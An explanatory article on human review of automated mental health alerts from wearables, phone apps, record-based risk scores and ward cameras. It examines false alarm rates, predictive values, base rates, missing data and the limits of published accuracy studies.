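# Human oversight of automated alerts from continuous mental health monitoring

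## How continuous monitoring produces a mental health alert

Continuous mental health monitoring collects data about a person's body and behaviour, hour by hour, through a smartwatch or phone so that software can search it for signs of mental illness. When the software finds such signs, it can send an alert, which is a message that it has inferred an illness, a worsening or a danger. The alert goes to a health server, a computer system that shows it to clinical staff. A reviewer, who may be a psychiatrist, a nurse or a care coordinator, then has to read it and decide what happens next. Human oversight includes the reviewer's decision and many related matters, such as how staff discover that an alert was wrong and who is responsible for the result.

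No blood test detects depression, so clinicians rely on interviews and on self-report, meaning a person's answers to a questionnaire about symptoms. Months can pass between appointments. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people seek help only once their symptoms are severe. Passive data, which a device gathers without the person doing anything, might fill the gap between appointments with information such as movement, sleep, heart rate and location. Researchers often call collecting these data digital phenotyping. The main hope, according to *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026), is that a person's habits shift before a relapse becomes obvious in the clinic.

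A watch can record a person's pulse, but software has to infer from the pulse and other signals that the person is depressed. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, treat this inference as what sets the technology apart. Developers they interviewed also worried that, with consumer devices, it can be hard to tell a real bodily change from a sensor error.

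### From the wrist to the health server

*MHDeep* (Hassantabar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), from Princeton University, was an early description of a complete system that would carry a signal from a patient's wrist to a physician's screen. The system collects data from two commercial devices. An Empatica E4 smartwatch on the non-dominant wrist records skin temperature, the time between heartbeats, acceleration, and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. A Samsung Galaxy S4 phone in the opposite front pocket records its own acceleration, rotation and orientation to gravity, as well as air temperature.

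Software aligns the two streams by their timestamps and cuts them into non-overlapping 15-second windows. Each window becomes a list of 2,325 numbers, of which 1,440 are movement readings from the watch's accelerometer (32 a second on each of three axes) and 15 come from the heartbeat.

The list then goes into a neural network, a program whose many internal weights were adjusted until its outputs matched a set of labelled examples. MHDeep has three of these networks, one each for major depressive disorder, bipolar disorder (episodes of mania and of depression) and schizoaffective disorder (hallucinations or delusions together with disturbed mood). Each network can output only "healthy" or its own disorder, so if the depression network received data from a person with bipolar disorder, neither possible output would be the right diagnosis.

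The Princeton team had data from only 74 people, far less than training a network usually takes. They fitted a statistical model to the real windows, drew 100,000 synthetic windows from it, and trained the networks on those before training them on the real ones. Synthetic data can make training more stable, but they come from the same few dozen people and add no information about anyone else. The team also pruned weak connections to make the networks small enough to run on a phone.

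MHDeep labels every window in a stretch of recording and gives the person the label that most windows received, because a single window is an unreliable basis for a diagnosis. On people whose data was not used in training, the best networks labelled 90.4% of windows correctly for schizoaffective disorder, 87.3% for depression and 82.4% for bipolar disorder. Voting raised accuracy per person to 100% for schizoaffective disorder using 40 minutes of recording (160 windows), 100% for depression using 16 minutes (64 windows) and 90% for bipolar disorder using 22 minutes (88 windows). Voting works when a network's mistakes are scattered through a recording, because the correct windows outnumber them. If the network mislabels most of a person's windows, a longer vote makes the wrong label look more certain without correcting it.

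The classifier's result becomes an alert in the last step, when the phone sends it to a health server. Medical professionals could then, in the paper's words, "quickly intervene" during a severe episode.

### What the Princeton study tested

Those accuracy figures come from very small test groups. The depression group had seven people, five of them healthy. The schizoaffective group had eight, also with five healthy, and the bipolar group had ten, split evenly. The team repeated the exercise with three different divisions of the same 74 participants, which helps a little. But the 40, 16 and 22 minutes are the points at which accuracy levelled off on the test participants, so the durations and the accuracy figures come from the same people.

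All the participants came through one psychiatric clinic in New Jersey. Twenty-five were healthy, 23 had bipolar disorder, 16 had schizoaffective disorder and 10 had major depression. Each wore the devices once, for about an hour and a half, while moving freely around a room. Nurses and physicians from the clinic's acute care units collected the data and supplied the diagnoses. The networks therefore learned to make one of the widest distinctions in psychiatry, between people already diagnosed with a serious illness and people with no mental disorder.

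Even that contrast may partly reflect the setting. The best networks for schizoaffective and bipolar disorder include air temperature among their inputs. If the healthy participants sat in different rooms from the patients, or came in a different season, a network could score well by using temperature to tell the groups apart. Hassantabar and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

Hassantabar and colleagues want the system to monitor people daily and tell a physician when someone "is experiencing an episode", but their study did not test this use. Detecting an episode requires distinguishing a person's bad weeks from their good ones. No participant wore the watch through an ordinary week at home or was recorded both when well and when ill, and no clinician received an alert.

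The paper includes little about what happens after the server sends an alert, beyond the hope of quick intervention. It names no reviewer and gives no response time or procedure for handling a wrong result. This is ordinary for an engineering paper about a classifier, but before a clinic switched such a system on, its managers would have to decide who opens an alert at three on a Sunday morning, what that person may do before speaking to the patient, how anyone would learn that the alert was mistaken, and how a mistaken diagnosis is removed from the patient's record.

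MHDeep's limits are typical of the field. Shen and colleagues reviewed 42 studies, published from 2015 to early 2025, that used passively collected data and machine learning to monitor diagnosed disorders. The median study had about 60 participants. Nineteen studies collected data for a week or less, and only one tested its model on an outside group.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A later system, MoodMon, did send alerts to clinicians. *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* (Sokół-Szawłowska, Święcicki and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with 100 patients with bipolar disorder or recurrent depression at eight outpatient clinics in Warsaw and Poznań. Each day the patient answered three neutral questions aloud into a phone app, which sent the recording to a secure server. Software on the server compared 19 acoustic features, such as pitch and pauses, with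 the patient's usual pattern, and a marked deviation raised an alert. The alert went to the patient, to a caretaker if the patient had chosen one, and to the psychiatrist's web portal. MoodMon is not purely passive, since the patient has to speak to it. Its alerts are also less specific than MHDeep's would be, because they indicate that something has changed but don't name a disorder or distinguish a slide into depression from a rise into mania.

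Psychiatrists contacted the patients and judged whether each alert was justified. The study team then assigned each day of each patient's monitoring to one of four categories.

| | Mental state had changed | No change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 1,151 (correct alerts) | 355 (false alarms) | 1,506 |
| **No alert** | 135 (missed changes) | 30,224 (correct silence) | 30,359 |
| **Total** | 1,286 | 30,579 | 31,865 |

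Sensitivity is the share of real changes that raised an alert, here 1,151 out of 1,286, or 89.5%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that raised an alert, here 355 out of 30,579, or about 1.2%. Many papers instead report specificity, the share of cases without the condition that raised no alert, which is 98.8% here. Sensitivity and the false positive rate both group cases by the patient's true condition and give the share in which the software raised an alert.

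A reviewer deciding whether to believe an alert can use the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Here it was 76.4% (1,151 of 1,506), so roughly one alert in four was false, even though the false positive rate was barely above 1%. The gap comes from the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people monitored over a stated period. Changes occupied only 4% of the patient-days, so a small error rate across a very large number of uneventful days still produced 355 false alerts.

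Overall accuracy hides all this. A program that never raised an alert would have been right on 96% of MoodMon's days, and useless.

MoodMon's 76.4% is probably too favourable. The clinics recruited only patients at high risk of relapse; those with bipolar disorder had gone through at least two changes of phase in the preceding 14 months. Relapse would be less common among steadier patients, so a larger proportion of the software's alerts would be false. The psychiatrists also knew when an alert had prompted the contact, and Sokół-Szawłowska and colleagues accept that this probably made the alerts seem more useful than they were. The study also counted an alert as correct when something other than the mood disorder, such as stress or a physical illness, explained the change. The box for correct silence is a problem too, because most of the "no change" labels must rest on what psychiatrists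 inferred about the days between contacts. They held 1,754 consultations in this phase of the study, which covered nearly 32,000 patient-days.

### Wearables, records and cameras

MHDeep and MoodMon both use a steady stream of new data from the patient. Two other types of system also send automated warnings to mental health staff. Far more clinicians have worked with these two types, so much of the evidence about how people handle such warnings comes from them.

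One kind of system calculates a risk score from medical records. The best-known example is REACH VET, the suicide-prevention programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, an algorithm goes through the health records of the department's patients once a month and picks out the 0.1% at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator at the facility sees their names on a dashboard and notifies the clinicians responsible, who reconsider each veteran's care and contact the veteran. The score uses no sensor data, so it doesn't reflect what the veteran did last night. The cut-off also fixes the workload in advance. A facility with 50,000 patients would get 50 names each month, however many patients were in crisis. In a streaming system without such a cap, the number of alerts rises with the number of people wearing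 devices and the hours they wear them.

The other sort of monitoring uses cameras. Oxevision, which English psychiatric hospitals have installed in bedrooms and seclusion rooms, measures pulse and breathing without touching the patient. It does not diagnose, and the patients it monitors are already in hospital with staff nearby.

Evidence from REACH VET and ward cameras applies only indirectly to a watch that infers depression in someone at home. REACH VET can show how clinicians respond to a list of names from an algorithm, but it provides no evidence about sensor faults or messages that arrive at 3 a.m. A nurse who doubts a ward camera's reading can check on the patient in person, which someone reviewing alerts from a health server cannot do.

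Only the record-based and camera systems are in routine use today. REACH VET has operated nationally since 2017 and now covers every facility in the veterans' health system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved to a second version of the algorithm in June 2025, adding variables that include military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). Use of Oxevision varies between NHS trusts. *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), prepared for the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into mental health care in Essex, records the system in 25 of the 26 mental health wards at one trust, while another has withdrawn it from most of its wards.

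Phone and wearable monitoring has reached patients mainly through research. Dormechele and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of digital monitoring and relapse. They found many feasibility and pilot projects, few validated systems for predicting relapse, and mixed results for wearables and predictive algorithms. *The Trifecta of Industry, Academic, and Health System Partnership* describes a six-week trial in Colorado, for which Epperson, Davis and colleagues built a phone system called Rhythms into a hospital group's health records. Rhythms used passive data largely to decide when to send the patient a questionnaire.

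*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, by Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, reports the largest recent test of phone monitoring within an ordinary specialist service. The Danish trial randomised 201 outpatients with long-standing bipolar disorder to three groups. One had daily phone monitoring, therapy exercises and feedback from clinicians, another had the same without the feedback, and the third had mood monitoring alone. After six months, the groups did not differ in mood instability or any other patient-reported outcome. Because all three groups had phone monitoring, the trial can't show whether monitoring is better than no monitoring. It does count against the assumption that patients improve once a clinician is watching the data.

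Some clinics have started using wearables. Scott Fears, chief medical officer of the clinic company Amae Health, said in an August 2026 *Psychiatric Times* interview, "Wearable-Derived Signals With the Strongest Evidence for Predicting Relapse in SMI," that one of the most useful warnings of relapse is that the patient stops wearing or charging the device. Staff notice the gap in the data and check in with the patient, though a lost charger would cause the same gap.

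## What makes an alert true or false

MoodMon's alerts counted as correct if the patient's mental state had changed, whatever the cause. If an alert had been defined as a sign of a relapse of bipolar disorder, some of the alerts counted as correct would have been false alarms, even with the same software and patients. Before anyone can mark an alert true or false, they have to decide what it means, how long to allow for it to come true, and whose judgement counts.

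### Three claims

| The alert's claim | What would show it correct | Period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person has a disorder | An interview finds that the person meets the diagnostic criteria | At least two weeks of symptoms for depression; the person's whole history for bipolar disorder | A clinician, ideally one who has not seen the alert |
| This person is relapsing or worsening | Symptom scores rise, or the person needs hospital care or a change of treatment | Usually one or two weeks from the alert | The treating team, or the patient through a questionnaire |
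| This person is in danger now | An urgent assessment finds a serious risk, or harm follows | Hours to days | Whoever assesses the patient; later, hospital and death records |

People with bipolar disorder still have it between episodes, so an alert that names the disorder can be correct in a week when the person is well. Accuracy at identifying the diagnosis therefore doesn't measure accuracy at identifying the person's current state. Osipov (2016), in *Towards automated symptoms assessment in mental health*, tested both on activity data. The software distinguished people with bipolar disorder from healthy people with 67% accuracy, and patients' depressed periods from their well ones with 85% accuracy.

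Relapse has no single definition. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies, which identified relapse by symptom scores, hospital admissions or changes of medication. For *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026) monitored 92 patients of two psychiatric centres in Madrid through a phone app and identified relapses from the patients' health records. Depending on the diagnosis, a relapse could be a hospital admission, a return to drug use or an episode of self-harm.

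Whether an alert counts as true depends as much on the time allowed as on the event. Salom and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if a relapse followed within seven days. An alert nine days before an admission would therefore count as a false alarm, and the admission would count as missed unless another alert came within the seven days before it. Hammoud, Georgiades and colleagues (2026), in *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis*, allowed twelve months. Such a prediction can be correct without giving a nurse any reason to ring the patient this week.

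Claims of danger are harder to judge true or false because they concern a probability. *Beyond Step Count* (Ortiz and Mulsant, 2024) gives the example of an older white man with depression and alcohol use, whose chance of suicide in the next year may be 100 times that of the general population but is still only about 1%. An alert that he is at raised risk is true even if he does not kill himself that year, but an alert that he will kill himself would be false for about 99 in 100 such men. One man's outcome can't show whether the 1% estimate was right, so checking such estimates takes many alerts. If they are accurate, about one in ten of the people whose risk the software puts at 10% should come to harm. None of the accuracy studies described below tested a claim of immediate danger, so their results can't support one.

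### How far clinicians agree

The usual standard for a disorder is a clinician's diagnosis, but two clinicians who see the same patient often disagree. The American Psychiatric Association measured this in field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual, by having two clinicians interview each patient separately. Researchers express the result as kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

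κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder (the form with full mania) and 0.50 for schizoaffective disorder, according to Seemüller in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual. For major depression it was 0.28, a level that *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable".

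Suppose that two clinicians each diagnose a given disorder in 20% of a clinic's patients. When the first clinician makes the diagnosis, the chance that the second does too is 0.20 + κ × 0.80, which is 65% for bipolar I disorder, 60% for schizoaffective disorder and 42% for major depression. If software raised an alert for every patient the first clinician diagnosed with depression, and for no one else, the second clinician would judge 58% of those alerts to be false.

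Disagreement between clinicians matters less when the choice is as easy as MHDeep's, because they would seldom differ on it. Most of the people an alert service would have to assess fall somewhere between the clear cases.

### When the standard is a questionnaire

Developers train many models to predict a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosis, because patients can fill in a questionnaire every week and clinicians can't interview everyone that often. The developers then judge whether an alert was true or false by comparing it with the score.

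In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) followed 178 Canadian outpatients who wore a smart ring and completed the Altman scale each week. The scale has five questions about symptoms of mania or hypomania, its milder form, and a maximum score of 20. With a cut-off of 10, the team found 133 symptomatic periods in 43 people. Using the scale's standard cut-off of 6 instead roughly tripled the number of periods to detect, to 392 in 93 people.

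The team also trained a separate model for each cut-off. The two models were about equally accurate at separating symptomatic periods from well ones, yet their risk scores for the same stretches of data were almost uncorrelated (0.016). Halabi and colleagues conclude that the two cut-offs capture different sets of periods. That may be right, but the result is odd because any score of 10 also passes a cut-off of 6, so two good models should agree on the severe cases. A mistake in matching up the stretches would also produce a correlation near zero.

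A deeper problem with using self-report for mania is that people who are becoming manic often don't notice it, which is why Halabi and colleagues want passive monitoring. They cite research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, while over 80% recognised past depression. But they use the patient's self-rating as their standard, so if the ring detects an episode that the patient doesn't recognise, they count it as a false alarm.

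Questionnaires also combine symptoms that a sensor can distinguish. *Sleep and Activity Patterns as Transdiagnostic Behavioral Biomarkers in Psychiatry* points out that the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression scale, doesn't separate sleeping too much from sleeping too little. A watch records these as opposites, so a model trained on PHQ-9 scores has to learn that either can mean depression.

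### Hard cases

A woman whose husband died six weeks ago moves less and sleeps badly, and her watch records both correctly. An alert that her behaviour has changed is true, but whether an alert for major depression is true has depended on the edition of the diagnostic manual. DSM-IV excluded that diagnosis in the first two months after a death unless the symptoms were especially severe. DSM-5 dropped the exclusion, the subject of Seemüller's commentary, so a clinician may now diagnose depression in her if she meets the other criteria. Her step count would look much the same in grief and in depression, so it can't show whether the depression alert is true.

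A traveller who has crossed eight time zones may be walking about at 3 a.m. after four hours' sleep, and so may someone entering a manic episode. The Altman scale measures elation, overconfidence, reduced need for sleep, talkativeness and energy, but a watch can pick up signs of only two of these, sleep and energy. An alert for mania is false if the traveller is exhausted, in ordinary spirits and back to normal within days.

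Whether the software would raise that alert depends on how it works. *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to infer the time of day from a patient's pulse and movement. It treats unusual uncertainty as a sign of relapse, so a body clock eight hours out of step could well set it off. The model of Halabi and colleagues might not raise an alert, because their patients' sleep and activity became more regular during hypomanic periods. If the traveller has bipolar disorder, a mistaken alert may still be worth a phone call, since lost sleep can help bring on an episode.

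People with psychosis gave everyday examples of this problem in interviews for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*. Exercise raises the pulse, and a week at home is not necessarily social withdrawal. One participant sleeps until about one in the afternoon two or three times a week and simply enjoys it. Participants suggested that somebody who knows the patient should review the software's output.

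Acting on an alert can also make it look false. Suppose a nurse rings a patient after an alert, learns that he is sleeping three hours a night and arranges a change of medication, and he doesn't relapse. A study that compares alerts with later admissions would count this as a false alarm, and it would make more of these errors when staff respond well. MoodMon's psychiatrists avoided this problem by judging each patient on contact, but they knew about the alert, which may have influenced their judgement. Silent testing, in which the software runs on live data without showing its output to staff, avoids both problems, but it also means that nobody helps the patients it flags.

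An alert is sometimes counted as false because the record is wrong. Ghelfi and colleagues describe a study that looked for signs of relapse in Facebook posts rather than sensor data. When its researchers went back to the patients' charts, they found that many of the apparent false alarms coincided with real deterioration.

A true alert can also be useless. An alert about a relapse adds nothing if a psychiatrist saw the patient for it yesterday and changed the treatment, or if the alert arrives on the morning of an admission. The correct alerts in the Madrid study came an average of 3.4 days before the recorded relapse, which leaves time for a phone call but perhaps not for an appointment.

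Clinics should count these redundant alerts separately from false alarms because the remedies differ. A false alarm is a wrong inference, which can be addressed with better data, a better model or a higher threshold. To reduce redundant alerts, the software must be linked to the appointment record so that it can hold back alerts about problems staff are already treating. A higher threshold could make redundancy worse by removing the early, uncertain alerts and leaving the obvious ones.

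### Missed episodes and missing data

When the software misses an episode, nobody receives an alert, and staff find out only if the patient, a relative or a hospital contacts them. The software may have received the data and detected nothing unusual, or it may have had no data to analyse because the battery was flat or the patient had stopped wearing the device. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* also lists displaced sensors, software faults and failed synchronisation as causes of missing data.

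Published sensitivity figures usually leave out episodes without data. Salom and colleagues analysed only relapses with enough data beforehand, and Halabi and colleagues dropped any stretch of data less than 80% complete. The Greek e-Prevention project had recruited 24 patients when it tested relapse detection, but only 10 had usable smartwatch data (Zlatintsi, Filntisis and colleagues, 2022, *E-Prevention*).

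The median participant in the Canadian study did not wear the ring for about 20% of the follow-up. If episodes were as likely during such gaps as at any other time, a service whose software caught 92% of the episodes it had data for would catch only about 74% of all episodes.

A phone left at home can give misleading data. The Madrid app sensibly distinguishes a true zero, such as no steps on a phone that is switched on and connected, from a day when no data arrived, but this doesn't show whether the patient has the phone with them. A connected phone left behind records no steps and a day spent at home, which could cause a false alarm for withdrawal or hide the restless day of a patient who is becoming manic and has gone out without it.

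Gaps in the data can be informative, which is why staff at Amae Health check on patients whose data stop. *A standardized workflow for long-term longitudinal actigraphy data processing* calls it plausible that people with depression take the device off when they relapse, and describes plans to include non-wear in predictive models. In hypomania, data may instead go missing less often when patients have symptoms. Halabi and colleagues found activity data missing from 11.4% of symptomatic periods and 15.1% of well ones, and daily mood ratings missing from 7.8% and 24.2%, respectively. However, their comparison can't include weeks in which the patient didn't complete the mania scale, so someone too ill to answer anything would not appear in it.

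These findings support a message that reports only that the data have stopped. If a model treats non-wear as a symptom, it can report a flat battery as a relapse, and the reviewer may be unable to tell the difference. The message also needs a threshold, because if 100 patients each go without the device one day in five, a message for every missing day would mean about 20 messages a day. A better trigger is a gap that is unusually long for that patient, and the first response can be to ask about the charger. Deleting the app is different, since it may be a sign of illness or a decision to stop being monitored.

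### Accuracy in recent studies

Most of the evidence comes from small studies. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* covers 57 studies, 34 of which had 50 or fewer participants. *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring* covers 203 studies in psychosis and schizophrenia, and only two of them developed models to predict relapse within the following week.

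Several studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen relapse day higher than a randomly chosen ordinary day. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would have an AUC of 1.

**Psychosis.** Ghelfi and colleagues report sensitivities ranging from 25% to 77%. In the study with 77% sensitivity, only 6% of alerts were correct. The range omits a study of seven patients that reported 99%, which fell to 85% when its researchers tested the model on 30 other people. Four of the ten studies used the same American group of patients and three used the e-Prevention group, so the studies are not fully independent.

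Two later analyses of e-Prevention data were discouraging. In *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering*, Yan, Speed and Taylor (2025) used 2,699 days of recordings from 10 patients, including 560 relapse days. They trained a model for each patient on ordinary days and tested it on other days from the same patient. The best of eight versions, which used only data from sleep, reached an AUC of 0.63. Tsalkitzis and colleagues worked with eight patients and reported an 8% improvement over the winner of a competition on the same data, but this was for an average of the AUC and a second measure. Their AUC alone was between 0.50 and 0.52, which means the system ranked relapse days about as well as chance.

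Hammoud and colleagues did better with self-report. They asked 256 people in England and Wales who had had a first episode of psychosis to answer short daily questions about who they were with and how they felt about it. About 20% relapsed within a year, according to interviews and health records. A model that used five answers from the first month flagged everyone in the validation data who relapsed, but it also flagged 42% of those who did not, and 38% of its flags were correct. The team has not tested it on a separate group of patients.

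In bipolar disorder, Halabi and colleagues report the strongest results for passive data, with 92% sensitivity and a 12% false positive rate on people whose data were not used to train the model. The software uses ring data from the same week as the questionnaire, so it detects a state that is already present rather than forecasting one. The results probably look better than they should because the team picked the cut-off that worked best on the test results and included only the 43 people who had at least one symptomatic period. The false alarm rate among the other 135 people is unknown.

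In *Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms*, Ortiz, Halabi and colleagues (2025) followed 127 outpatients for about a year and looked for depressive episodes, which they defined as two or more weeks of high PHQ-9 scores. Sudden changes in the variability of daily steps preceded the onset by a median of seven days, with 79% sensitivity and 86% specificity. They report no separate test group. They also filled gaps in the sensor data with the patient's average for depressed or well days, depending on how the day was labeled. Live software could not do this without those labels, but only 2% to 3% of the sensor data were missing, so the effect was probably small. Because the PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks, its scores can lag behind symptoms. The team backdated its labels to allow for this, but part of the seven-day lead may still come from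 that lag.

Results look weaker where clinicians rated the depression. *Self-assessment and rest-activity rhythm monitoring for effective bipolar disorder management* describes 16 patients and 65 ratings, 15 of which indicated a relapse. Wrist activity alone detected 4 of the 15, self-report detected 8, and the two together detected 10. With numbers this small, one or two patients could substantially change these results.

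**Mixed diagnoses.** The Madrid patients had bipolar disorder, personality disorder, addiction or a combination, and the app followed them for 123 days on average. There were 40 relapses among 21 people. At a false positive rate of 5%, the software caught 40% of relapses and raised about 600 alarms, of which 2.6% were correct. Salom and colleagues tuned the software on the same relapses they used to test it, and they say it is not ready for clinical use.

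The full system had an AUC of 0.83, but a version whose only input was whether the day fell on a weekend had an AUC of 0.77. The day of the week doesn't show how a patient is behaving, so much of the apparent accuracy may come from something else, such as the days on which staff record relapses or the way the software handles time.

**Depression without bipolar disorder.** There is even less evidence for this group. *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety* (2025), which aims to predict changes in symptom severity from consumer wearables, describes earlier such work as limited. *Wearable-Based Assessment for Relapse Prediction Following Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Depression* is a plan for a feasibility study, and reports that no validated biological marker of relapse after that treatment is known. MoodMon included people with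 recurrent depression, but its monitoring was not purely passive.

| Study | People and follow-up | Standard | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Tested on unseen data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 10 with psychotic disorders; 2,699 days in all | Clinicians' relapse labels | AUC 0.63 | None given | New days, same people |
| Tsalkitzis and colleagues | 8 with psychotic disorders; about 370 days each | e-Prevention relapse labels | AUC about 0.5 | None given | New days, same people |
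| Hammoud and colleagues | 256 after a first psychosis; 12 months | Interviews and health records | 100% | 42% | Internal validation only |
| Halabi and colleagues | 43 of 178 with bipolar disorder; about 540 days | Weekly self-rating | 92% | 12% | New people, but cut-off chosen on test results |
| Ortiz and colleagues | 127 with bipolar disorder; about 380 days | PHQ-9 score | 79% | 14% | No separate test group |
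| Salom and colleagues | 92 with mixed diagnoses; about 123 days | Health records | 40% | 5% | No |

The sensitivities in the table cannot be ranked against each other because each was measured at a different false positive rate. When Salom and colleagues let the false positive rate rise from 5% to 10%, sensitivity rose from 40% to 61% with the same software and patients. The studies also differ in what counts as one false positive: a wrongly flagged day in Madrid, a stretch of more than a week in the Canadian ring study, and a person in the study of first-episode psychosis.

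## How many false alarms to expect

Before switching a system on, a clinic can estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) of its alerts from the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the base rate.

Suppose software checks N people once a week, and a share b of them begin an episode that week. With sensitivity s, it raises N × b × s correct alerts. The other N × (1 − b) people are well, and a false positive rate of f produces N × (1 − b) × f false alerts among them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts makes N cancel out:

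PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the software monitors 1,000 people, 20 of whom begin an episode each week. Its sensitivity is 70% and its false positive rate is 6.8%, close to what MHDeep's depression network achieved on 15-second windows of data. The software catches 14 of the 20 episodes and misses six. It also flags about 67 of the 980 people who are well. The reviewer gets about 81 alerts each week, of which about 17% are correct.

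Twenty onsets a week is a fairly high assumption, since it comes to about one episode per person per year. The Madrid patients relapsed at a similar rate (40 times in roughly 1,600 patient-weeks), but they were an unstable group. A more stable group would produce fewer correct alerts and almost as many false ones.

| Onsets per 1,000 people per week (assumed) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
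|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 61 | 53% |
| 20 | 14 | 67 | 17% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 68 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 68 | 1% |

Better sensitivity would help only a little. If the software caught all 20 episodes, 23% of its alerts would be correct, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise the share to 30%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 70 / 6.8, or about 10. Before an alert, the odds that a given person is starting an episode are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The alert multiplies those odds by 10, to roughly 1 to 5. With a likelihood ratio of 10, most alerts are correct only when the base rate is above about 9%.

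A ratio of 10 is high for a wearable. A test that performs at chance has a ratio of 1, so its alerts are correct only at the base rate, which is 2% in this example. The smartwatch system that Tsalkitzis and colleagues tested performed close to chance, with an AUC of about 0.5.

Published predictive values are often much higher because researchers test on groups in which illness is common. In MHDeep's depression test, two in seven participants were depressed, and at that base rate the same error rates would make about 80% of positive results correct. With equal numbers of ill and well people, the figure would be 91%. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, warns that this kind of design may explain some of the high predictive values reported for suicide and self-harm.

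### Repeated tests

A weekly check is a simplification, because continuous monitoring tests the same person over and over. A day contains 5,760 15-second windows. If MHDeep's depression network mislabels 6.8% of them, it will produce about 390 false positives a day for a healthy person who wears the watch all day.

Sending a clinician 390 messages about one person would be impractical, so a working system has to combine its windows into fewer decisions. Suppose it makes one decision a day, with the same 6.8% false alarm rate. If errors are independent from day to day, a well person has a 39% chance of at least one false alert in a week (1 − 0.932⁷) and an 88% chance in 30 days.

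If the errors always fall on the same people, the software flags the same 6.8% of well people every day, so the weekly figure is still 6.8%.

For every 1,000 well people, there are about 476 false alerts a week, whether the errors are independent or clustered. Independent errors are spread over 389 people, most of whom get one or two alerts, while clustered errors produce a daily alert about each of 68 people. Waiting a day to see whether an alert recurs would filter out most of the independent errors but none of the clustered ones.

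Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Some causes of error, such as night shifts or a medicine that changes the pulse, last for months, while others, such as a cold or a late party, pass quickly. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* gives two general reasons why repeated tests on one patient are not truly independent. The conditions are often the same, and the biological quantity being measured changes smoothly, so tests close together tend to agree. This applies especially to windows of pulse data only 15 seconds apart.

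Suppose 10% of well people have a 50% chance of a false alert each day, and the other 90% have a 2% chance. The average is still 6.8%, but the software now flags about 22% of well people at least once in a week, and the 10% at higher risk account for nearly three quarters of the false alerts.

Breast screening provides real data on clustering, though the test is very different. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 18.2% of women had at least one false positive over ten visits. The figure was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for those without. The chance of a first false positive was 4.1% at the first visit and 1.5% by the sixth. If it had stayed at 4.1%, about 34% of women would have had one after ten visits. Clustering would produce a decline like this, because the women most prone to false positives tend to have their first one early,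 but comparison with earlier images may also have reduced errors at later visits.

The evidence from wearables is more limited. In *Ride, Track, and Recover*, Ta, Salgin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 14 American veterans with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, ten of whom took part in a week-long ride of about eight hours a day. An Apple Watch used heart rate and movement to detect hyperarousal, a state of heightened physical alertness. Each detection triggered a prompt for the wearer to choose whether to record a moment of stress. The share of detections that wearers confirmed varied substantially between veterans, and those with more severe symptoms confirmed more.

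That pattern could mean that false alarms cluster in certain people. It could also arise with the same error rates for everyone, because a veteran who has more real episodes will have a larger share of correct detections. Either way, a single predictive value for a whole clinic would be too high for some patients and too low for others.

### What majority voting can fix

MHDeep's majority vote is one of a family of rules that call a result positive if at least k of n tests are positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* covers these rules. For depression, MHDeep used 64 windows, so a majority is 33. If each window from a healthy person independently had a 6.8% chance of being wrongly classified as positive, the chance of a false alarm would be less than one in a billion billion.

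The independence needed here is conditional, meaning that once we know whether the person is ill, one result doesn't help predict the next. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that, under this condition, repeating even a weak test for a rare disease enough times leads to the right answer. The paper also uses this result to check for independence, because if repeated tests do worse than independence predicts, their errors are linked.

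MHDeep's bipolar network fails that check. On average, it mislabelled 16.7% of windows from healthy people and 20.7% of windows from people with bipolar disorder. At those rates, a vote over 88 independent windows would almost never be wrong. But accuracy per person levelled off at 90%, so the errors must have been heavily concentrated in some people or groups.

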